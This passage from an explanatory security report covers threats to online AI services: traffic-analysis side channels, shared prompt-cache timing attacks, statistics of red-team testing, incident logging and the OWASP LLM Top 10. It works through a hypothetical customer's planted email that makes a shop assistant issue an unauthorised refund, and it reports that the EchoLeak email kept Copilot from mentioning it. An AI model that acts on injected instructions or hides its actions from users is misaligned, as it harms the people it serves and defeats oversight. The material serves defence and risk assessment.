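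The researchers projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they report that the detector found a fifth of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision, meaning every conversation it flagged was on the topic. For eight models, precision was still 100% when the detector found half.

As with membership inference, even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose an internet provider watches a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, and its detector finds 20 of the 100. If it also flags more than 20 of the unrelated conversations, most of its alarms are false.

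| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% |

The experiment was too small to tell these rates apart. Its published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. For four models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the detector had to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among 2,340 would produce exactly that drop. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 780 would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. In the setting above, only about 1.5% of the conversations it flagged would be on the topic.

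The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that a government could identify everyone who asks about a forbidden subject. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes the precision figures as projections but the threat as practical. An observer could identify people more reliably by watching the same person for months and acting only after several flags. The detectors also improved with more training data.

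McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied. All the results above predate the fixes.

On one model hosted by Microsoft, padding reduced the detector's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. This small drop may understate the benefit of padding, because the topic was far more common in the data used for scoring than in real traffic. Microsoft judges that, with padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk.

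*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that traffic also reveals which model is answering. Its detector correctly identified which of ten models was in use 97.7% of the time and which of six kinds of prompt was sent 76.7% of the time. For groups of agents working together, it identified the kind of task up to 90.7% of the time. The detector knew the full list of possibilities, and the models ran on the researchers' own machines, so the study doesn't show how well commercial providers' padding works.

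### Faster decoding

Padding hides sizes but not timing, and some methods for speeding up a model make the timing depend on the text. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. When the text is predictable, more of these tokens pass the check and the output arrives in bursts. Surprising text arrives more slowly.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) inferred the language and topic of conversations from the timing and size of traffic on the ChatGPT website. German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognise. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that speculative decoding, which guesses upcoming tokens and then checks them, produces packet patterns that depend on the text. According to *Speedbumps* (2026), other researchers have used these patterns to recognise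 individual queries and, in some systems that take their guesses from retrieved documents, to learn about those documents.

### Shared prompt caches

Before a model writes its first token, it must process the whole context. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a shop's instructions to the model, so providers save the results of this work in a cache. If a later request starts with the same tokens, the model reuses the saved results and starts answering sooner. It can reuse them only up to the first token that differs, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it.

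If customers share a cache, a fast answer can reveal what someone else has sent. Suppose a rival has obtained what may be the kitchen shop's confidential instructions. The rival sends them to the same provider and measures how long the first token takes to arrive. A quick reply suggests that somebody sent the same text recently, so the copy is probably genuine. This attack can only confirm a guess, whereas the ChatGPT cache bug of 2023 exposed users' data directly.

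*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long prompt of random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The study compared 250 response times for these partly matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. It reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million tests.

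Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

In principle, an attacker could recover an unknown prompt by trying every possible next token, keeping the one that gets a fast reply, and repeating. Gu and colleagues couldn't make this work. After one wrong token, all later guesses fail too. The service also caches each guess, so a repeated guess may get a fast reply only because the attacker already tried it.

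Later attacks have succeeded in the laboratory under conditions that made them much easier. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026), the attacker chose each token from 21 candidates that always included the right one, and needed 63 requests per token. Without this shortlist, the same method would need 150,000 requests per token for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

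### Routers that undo the separation

Providers now usually separate caches by account or organisation, but a router such as OpenRouter may send all its customers' requests through its own account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. None shared a cache between accounts when he connected directly, but all three did when he connected through OpenRouter. Every test prompt from one OpenRouter account was available in the cache to another at Groq, compared with only 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own key for the provider.

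Fahey reported this to OpenRouter in November 2025. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, later found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. None of the five open-source gateways they tested separated customers by default.

Sun and colleagues mostly didn't need to measure response times, because many providers report how many tokens came from the cache. In their four-request test, Anna sends a new text, Ben sends the same text, Anna repeats it, and Ben sends a different one. If only Anna's repeat uses the cache, she and Ben have separate caches. If Ben's copy uses it too, they share a cache, and Ben can tell that someone sent that text before him.

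On one commercial route, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text without seeing it. Each piece had only four possibilities on average, so the text was much easier to recover than a stranger's email would be.

Like a router, the shop sends all its customers' requests under its own account. Carl would learn little from this, since he sees neither the token counts nor the exact context. The shop can still put a random code for each customer between the common instructions and any personal text. The instructions stay in the shared cache, and Carl can't match Anna's text without her code. Sun and colleagues estimate that a split at this point would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

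### Leaks through the queue

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that when customers share a graphics processor, a provider cannot protect a shared cache by delaying fast replies until they look slow. If a cached text lets one request skip work, every request waiting behind it is processed sooner. The attacker sends a guessed text in the middle of a burst of small requests, then uses the timing of the later replies to infer how much work the processor did on the guess. On an idle machine, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish about 68 milliseconds sooner.

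*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that busy servers and faster processors make cached replies harder to recognise, but an attacker may still recognise them by watching the queue. With realistic traffic at up to half the machine's capacity, the guessed request's response time revealed little about whether a 1,024-token text was in the cache, but the timing of the requests around it revealed this almost every time.

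Here too, the reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate. Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive result is right at least 62% of the time if one guessed text in 100 is in the cache, but that the minimum falls to 14% if one in 1,000 is. The attack also did badly when a service spread requests over four machines without regard to their caches, because a single guess usually reached a machine that hadn't cached the text.

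### What each defence costs

| Defence | Bandwidth | Speed | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | A little more per token | No noticeable change | Timing and the number of tokens |
| Batching, which sends several tokens together | Slightly less | Text appears in jumps | The size and timing of each batch |
| Random delay, to hide cached replies | No change | Average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply in Sun and Xiao's tests | A weak signal that repeated tests may strengthen |
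| Per-customer caches | No change | Slower first token when customers send the same text | Sharing among people who use one account |

Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tried, but for GPT-4o mini it reduced the detector's score only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They also tried adding fake packets, which kept replies fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The shop's replies are short, so it could send each one whole. At 50 tokens a second, Anna would wait two seconds for a 100-token reply, and an eavesdropper would see only its total length and the delay.

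Of the four defences, per-customer caches protect best against leaks to other customers. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three widely used serving programs look up cached text without checking whose it is, so a provider has to add the customer's identity to the lookup. *Mirage* (2026) describes a compromise called SafeKV, which tries to detect private text and share only the rest. Private text that SafeKV fails to detect is still shared, which can reveal that someone sent it.

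### Older attacks on encrypted traffic

CRIME and BREACH, two attacks from the early 2010s, also used the length of encrypted messages. Websites compress pages by replacing repeated text with short references. An attacker who could get a guess into the same page as a secret could tell when the guess was right, because the compressed page was slightly smaller. Websites can stop this by not compressing secrets together with a visitor's text. Streaming has no equally simple fix, because the whole reply is the secret and its length varies with its content.

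Website fingerprinting, a closer match, identifies which page someone is visiting from packet sizes and timing, even through the anonymity network Tor, although Pouryousef and colleagues note that laboratory results may not carry over to real traffic. The leak from streamed replies is an altered risk for the same reason. A service needs encryption, but encryption leaves the pattern of sizes and timing visible, and padding and batching only partly hide it.

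Shared prompt caches carry a risk that ordinary web caches already had. By 2000, researchers were using cache timing to learn about people's web browsing, and browsers now keep separate caches for different sites. Separating prompt caches by customer works the same way, as long as every company that handles a request keeps them separate.

No published research appears to document a real attacker using either leak. When Cloudflare introduced padding, it said it had seen no malicious use. This is only mildly reassuring, since an eavesdropper leaves no trace and a cache probe looks like an ordinary request.

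Traffic patterns matter most to people whose government or internet provider might punish them for discussing certain topics, such as journalists and protesters. Microsoft suggests that they use providers with padding, turn off streaming and avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks. It also suggests a VPN, which stops the local network from seeing which service they use, though the VPN company can still see the traffic. Cache sharing matters most to businesses that send confidential documents or instructions through a router, and they can avoid it by using their own provider keys. For a shop that discusses kettles, both leaks are much less urgent than an open database.

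## Testing the service and ranking the risks

The assessor now has a long list of possible weaknesses, from open databases to the size of encrypted packets, and the shop can't fix them all at once. To decide which to fix first, the assessor needs to know which attacks work on this assistant. Finding out requires some changes to ordinary security testing, because a model can respond differently to the same message each time.

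### Repeating each attack

If a customer changes order 1182 to 1183 in a web address, a second try will normally give the same result as the first, whether or not it shows a stranger's order. The assistant is less predictable because the service usually picks each token partly at random from the most likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's machines occasionally change which token ranks as most likely, and every later token depends on that one.

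One failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If Carl's hidden paragraph works 5% of the time, a single try will fail 95% of the time, and the assessor needs about 60 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Repeating the test is cheap, since a conversation with three ordinary requests costs the shop about five cents and 300 tries cost about $16.

Some tests can leave out the model, so they need to be run only once. The assessor can call the refund tool directly, with Anna's login and Carl's order number. If the code rejects the request, it will also reject the same request from the model. These tests should come first because they are quick and give a definite result.

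When a test does include the model, the assessor should judge the model by what it did, not by the wording of its reply. The model might write "I've refunded your whisk" without calling the refund tool, which would confuse Anna but cost nothing. It might also issue the refund without mentioning it. So the assessor should connect the assistant to a test copy of the payment system and check the payments afterwards.

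It helps to count the model's calls to the refund tool separately from the refunds paid. If the model called the tool for Carl's refund in 12 of 300 tries and the tool's check blocked all 12, the attack failed only because of that check. The assessor should also run about a hundred genuine refund requests, since a defence that blocks those makes the assistant useless for refunds.

The results apply only to the system as it was on the day of the test. The assessor should record the model's exact version, the provider, the temperature and other settings, the developers' instructions, the tool descriptions and the searchable documents. The shop should repeat the tests whenever any of these changes. It should also repeat them on a schedule, because a provider may update a model without changing its name, and a router may switch providers. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed for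 a while, which makes unannounced changes less likely.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose the assessor makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

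This limit covers only the attacks tried. If all 300 attempts used the same email, it applies only to that email. Using ten emails 30 times each may add little, because successes tend to cluster, as they did in the tests of Opus 5. In the extreme case, each email either always works or never does, so the 300 attempts are no more informative than ten. Even if 26% of all such emails worked, a random ten would include no working ones about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The assessor should therefore use most of the attempts on different attacks and repeat the ones that come close to working, though the results still won't set a limit for kinds of attack that nobody tried.

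Comparing two versions of a model takes many attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds in none of 300 attempts before an update and three of 300 after it. If the update changed nothing, all three successes would still fall in the second batch one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the model got worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the assessor would need about 2,300 attempts on each version. The assessor should still check what the model did in each of the three successes, because each shows how an attack can work.

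A test report can also mislead by leaving things out. Respan, which sells such tests, recommends in its *OWASP LLM Top 10* matching every risk on a checklist to a feature that could expose the service to it. If the shop's assistant has no memory, the assessor can skip the test for false notes. Respan also recommends sorting tests by the access they need. An assessor who can use only the chat window can't check the gateway's packages or the origin of a model file, and should report these as untested rather than passed.

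### Logs for an incident

Suppose Carl's attack works after all, and three weeks later the shop's accountant notices a refund for a whisk that nobody returned. The payment record shows the order, the amount and the time. Staff also need to know which conversation led to the refund and which documents the search added to the context. The list of documents lets them find Carl's email and every other conversation in which the search returned it. Without the list, they would see only that the assistant refunded the whisk while talking to Anna, and they might suspect her.

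Staff can't rely on rerunning the conversation to find out what happened, because the model may not request the refund again and the provider may have replaced the model since. For each request, the application's log should therefore include the time, the logged-in account, the model version, identifiers for the retrieved documents, the tool calls with their details, and whether the shop's code allowed each call.

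Logging the full text of every context would give staff more information, but it would also create another copy of customers' messages to protect. The shop could keep the short record for a year and the full text for 30 days, with access limited to a few staff. That would have been long enough for the accountant's discovery. When investigating an older incident, however, staff might know which email was in the context but be unable to read it if someone has since deleted it.

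During an incident, the shop should first switch off the refund tool. The assistant can continue to answer questions unless it is also revealing private data. Staff should save the relevant logs before they are automatically deleted, then remove Carl's email from the search and check for other refunds linked to it. They should also replace any keys that the context or a tool exposed, and may have to notify customers whose data leaked. Finally, the assessor should add Carl's email to the test attacks and run it after every update.

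### Flaws without a patch or a database entry

An entry in a vulnerability database normally names a product, the affected versions and any version that fixes the flaw. LiteLLM's login bypass fits this format well, because installing the fixed version removes the flaw.

A model's tendency to act on emails like Carl's differs from an ordinary software flaw. It may appear in one attempt in 200, depend on the developers' instructions, and exist to some degree in every model. Nobody can find a faulty line of code and correct it. Further training by the provider may stop one email but not a similar one, and may change how the model handles ordinary requests. The shop can't install a corrected copy either, because the model runs on the provider's machines.

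Some attacks that use prompt injection do get an entry in a public database. EchoLeak has one because its discoverers could describe a specific series of steps in one product, and several of those steps involved ordinary software that Microsoft could repair. But a similar flaw in an assistant that only one shop uses will rarely be listed. A new European reporting deadline also took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, says it isn't aimed at agents with too much power.

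The shop therefore needs its own list of behavioural flaws. For each flaw, it can record the text that caused the behaviour, how often that text worked, the model version tested, and the check in the code that limits the damage.

### The OWASP list for language-model applications

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August. Press summaries disagree about the order of the risks, so the table follows the official document. Eric (2026) checked that document line by line in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, written for a Taiwanese technology site. The examples are invented.

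| Rank | Risk | Rank in 2025 | What it could look like at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Carl's email makes the model request a refund for his whisk |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply to Anna quotes Ben's email |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The refund tool accepts anyone's order |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A gateway update contains malware |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | The shop trains its email sorter on messages that Carl planted |
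| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A few very long requests use up the day's budget |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a five-year guarantee |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer gets the assistant to reveal a discount code |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search returns another company's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A reply runs as a script in Anna's browser |

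An assessor who uses these ranks as labels should always add the year. Respan points out that LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption. Eric found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

The list covers the model as one component of an application. If the model can call tools and its actions have consequences elsewhere, the project's leaders also refer readers to a separate OWASP list for agents, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The shop's assistant can issue refunds, so the assessor needs both lists.

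OWASP collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Its classifiers sorted the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. In the ranking, practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters and these incidents for one-quarter, because the leaders wanted the data to influence the order without letting "one noisy year" overturn practitioners' judgement.

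These weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, so it ranked eleventh at best. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means disclosure ranked second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP may have averaged more detailed scores instead of ranks, so that a big lead in the vote counted for more, or its leaders may have adjusted the result.

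### Why prompt injection has so few records

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Teams work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks are recorded in a public database, which means the count understates the risk.

This is plausible, but hard work on defence doesn't usually leave a vulnerability database empty. SQL injection has a complete fix, yet it still ranks second in MITRE's list. Defences against prompt injection are much weaker than that fix, as Nasr and colleagues' tests showed. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the effect of defence should be shrinking.

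Victims may also fail to notice attacks. Anna wouldn't see Carl's refund, and the EchoLeak email included an instruction that kept Copilot from mentioning the email. A wrong answer, by contrast, appears on the user's screen.

The choice of databases probably matters too. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in particular products, so they will miss most injections into companies' own assistants. A database of AI harm is likely to pick up cases that somebody noticed and wrote about. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, another open collection, includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and even has an entry for each test in a popular scanning tool. It leaves out biased output unless a security failure is involved, so prompt injection would presumably look much more common there.

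Another problem is that some categories are causes and others are effects. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in which OWASP makes this distinction. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are entry points. Misinformation, leaked data and runaway consumption are final effects, and the other four risks carry or amplify an attack between the two. If a planted email makes the assistant give Anna a false returns address, someone who sees only the reply will report a wrong answer. A system that gives each incident one label would then tend to undercount injections and overcount misinformation.

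Defences may well explain part of the low incident count, but we can't tell how much from the count alone. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many injections they blocked and how many got through. If defences have a large effect, companies with weak ones should have far more successful attacks than similar companies with strong ones. For now, the tests and competitions are a better guide to the risk than the incident records.

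### Wrong answers without an attacker

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top by incidents, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. OWASP defines it as wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is believable enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The first edition, in 2023, called this risk "Overreliance", which put more emphasis on users trusting the model too much.

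Some people would not call this a security risk, because nobody is attacking. An attacker looks for the one input in a million that works, so a security team worries about the worst case. Without an attacker, the average error rate is usually more informative, and the assessor can estimate it from a random sample of conversations. The people who can fix a wrong oven temperature on a help page are also usually not on the security team.

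The counterargument is that a wrong answer can do as much damage as an attack. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If an agent can change a live system, it might act on a wrong answer before anyone checks it. Eric adds that misinformation can do harm without any permissions or tools, because someone only has to believe an invented summary. Limiting an agent's tools therefore doesn't fully protect against misinformation.

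Attackers can also exploit mistakes that a model makes without being attacked. Slopsquatting works because models repeatedly invent the same package names. At the shop, customers might discover that the assistant wrongly approves refunds for worn-out pans, then tell each other how to ask for one.

It seems reasonable to treat a wrong answer as a security risk if an attacker can cause or predict it, or if it can trigger a protected action, such as a payment or a change to someone's access. Other wrong answers are quality or product safety problems, and may be more serious than many security flaws. For example, a user could be badly hurt if the assistant says a glass dish is safe on an open flame, and access controls would not prevent that.

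OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, up-to-date sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The shop can correct its help pages and have its code check every refund, as it would with any software. It can also show guarantee periods directly from the product database. But a model can still misstate a correct page, so the grade for this risk changes.

### Why the two OWASP lists don't share a scale

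OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list for language models and ordinary injection fifth on its list for web applications. These ranks don't show that prompt injection is more common or more dangerous, because the lists start from different evidence. The web list starts from tests of real applications, while the language model list starts from votes and incident records, which can't show what share of applications have any of its ten risks.

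The two lists also overlap. If a reply from the assistant runs as a script in Anna's browser, the flaw is both cross-site scripting, which falls under the fifth entry on the web list, and improper output handling, which is tenth on the AI list. A refund tool that accepts a stranger's order is both broken access control, first on the web list, and excessive agency, third on the AI list. In each case, the flaw and its repair are the same under either name. The ranks also don't show how far apart the risks are, since first place may be far ahead of second or almost level with it.

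The shop therefore can't use either list to decide what to repair first. According to Eric, OWASP's diagram shows attacks moving inwards from the entry points to the final effects, while defenders work outwards. They start with the harm the service most needs to avoid, then decide what each layer has to block.

### What the shop should repair first

The shop can compare its risks by their likelihood, the damage they would do and the work needed to fix them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits the missing check in the refund tool for the full $450,000. The expected loss is $4,500 a year, and a developer could add the check in half a day.

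Wrong answers might cost more in total. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations contain a mistake that takes $2 of staff time to sort out, that is $40 a day, or $14,600 a year. But if 20 days of work would halve the number of mistakes, each day of work would save $365 in the first year, compared with $9,000 for each day spent on the refund check. The shop should therefore fix the refund tool first. These inputs are guesses, but the refund check would still come first if the problem it prevents were ten times less likely.

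The next table ranks the risks for the assistant as first described, where the search includes the mailbox and nothing checks whose order the tool refunds. The likelihoods are judgements rather than measurements.

| Order | Risk at the shop | Likelihood | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds on other people's orders | High once someone tries | Up to $450,000 | Half a day of coding |
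| 2 | Open databases, logs or model servers | High if any are open, because scanners search constantly | Every stored conversation | Hours to change settings, then regular checks |
| 3 | Customers' emails in replies to strangers | High, even without an attack | Private messages from many customers | Remove the mailbox from the search |
| 4 | Stolen provider key | Moderate | Thousands of dollars a day or more | A few days for expiring keys, limits and alerts |
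| 5 | Tampered package | Low in any month | Every key and file on the machine | A day for a lock file and cooldown |
| 6 | Leak at a provider or router | Moderate, and hard for the shop to detect | Many conversations | Days to send less text, but some risk remains |
| 7 | Wrong answers | Almost certain every day | Usually small, occasionally serious | Continuous work |
| 8 | Expensive requests | Low to moderate | The daily budget, or a day without the assistant | A day or two for per-customer budgets |
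| 9 | Prompt injection that remains after the first three repairs | Moderate | Usually $50 or a misleading reply | No complete repair |
| 10 | Leaks through packet sizes or timing | Low | Small for conversations about kettles | Send short replies whole |

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list but ninth here, because the first and third repairs remove most of the harm it could do at this shop. Those repairs also protect against ordinary malfunctions. A service that has to read strangers' emails and send messages couldn't make those repairs, so it would have to rank prompt injection much higher. A counselling service would rank provider leaks and leaks through packet sizes higher, since exposing its conversations could ruin someone's life.

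### The threats compared

The table below grades each threat to online AI services in general. Where a grade depends on the service's design, the table lists both grades. The last column describes the kind of evidence for each threat, because a laboratory result and a real theft support different conclusions.

| Threat | Nearest ordinary counterpart | Does the ordinary fix suffice? | Grade | Kind of evidence |
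|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation stores and missing access checks | The same flaws on any website | Yes | Inherited | Real exposures, mostly found by researchers |
| Open model servers and gateway flaws | Unprotected servers and unpatched software | Yes | Inherited | Scans, honeypots and official records of exploitation |
| Outside companies that read prompts | A breach at a supplier | No, because the model has to read the text | Altered | A field experiment and breaches that companies confirmed |
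| Prompt injection | SQL injection and the confused deputy | No, because nothing separates commands from data | New | Laboratory tests, competitions and a few reported attacks |
| Excessive permissions | A program with too much access | No, because text can redirect whatever access remains | Altered | Demonstrations, votes and incident records |
| Unsafe output | Cross-site scripting | Yes for plain text, no for richer output | Inherited or altered | Demonstrations on commercial products |
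| Planted documents | False entries on a page that anyone can edit | Yes if only staff can write them, otherwise no | Inherited or altered | Laboratory tests |
| Mixed-up document stores | A missing access check | Yes | Inherited | Researchers' findings in a related product |
| False memories | Hostile text saved in a user's profile | Yes for fixed choices, no for free-form notes | Inherited or altered | Laboratory tests and attempts by real companies |
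| Tampered packages | The same attack on any software | Yes for unreviewed updates | Inherited | A real attack on LiteLLM |
| Invented package names | Malicious packages with misspelled names | Yes, with an approved list | Inherited | Measurements of models and a few malicious packages |
| Unsafe model files | Insecure deserialisation | Yes, with a safe format | Inherited | A well-understood mechanism |
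| Hostile text from outside tools | Malicious code from a supplier | No, because the text can change what the model does | Altered | Reasoning from the mechanism and laboratory tests |
| Poisoned training data | Hidden malicious code | No, because nobody can reliably find the behaviour | New | Laboratory tests on small models |
| Stolen model access | A stolen cloud credential | Yes | Inherited | Real bills and a honeypot |
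| Cost exhaustion | Requests designed to overload a website | No, because costly requests can look normal | Altered | Laboratory tests |
| Distillation without permission | Scraping | No, because useful answers are also training material | Altered | Accusations by developers and the US government |
| Calculation of internal values | An interface that reveals too much | Yes, by removing the features | Inherited | Demonstrations on commercial models |
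| Exposure of hidden context | Secrets in a web page's code | Yes for passwords and records, no for instructions the model must use | Inherited or new | Providers' reports and a well-understood mechanism |
| Extraction of training data and membership inference | A leak from a customer database | No, because a model's weights have no access check | New | Tests that are hard to interpret |
| Packet sizes and timing | Website fingerprinting | No, because encryption leaves the pattern visible | Altered | Laboratory tests and no known attacks |
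| Shared prompt caches | Shared web caches | Yes, by separating customers | Inherited | Tests on commercial services and no known attacks |
| Wrong answers | Software bugs and outdated pages | No, because a model can misstate a correct source | Altered | Incident records that favour visible mistakes |
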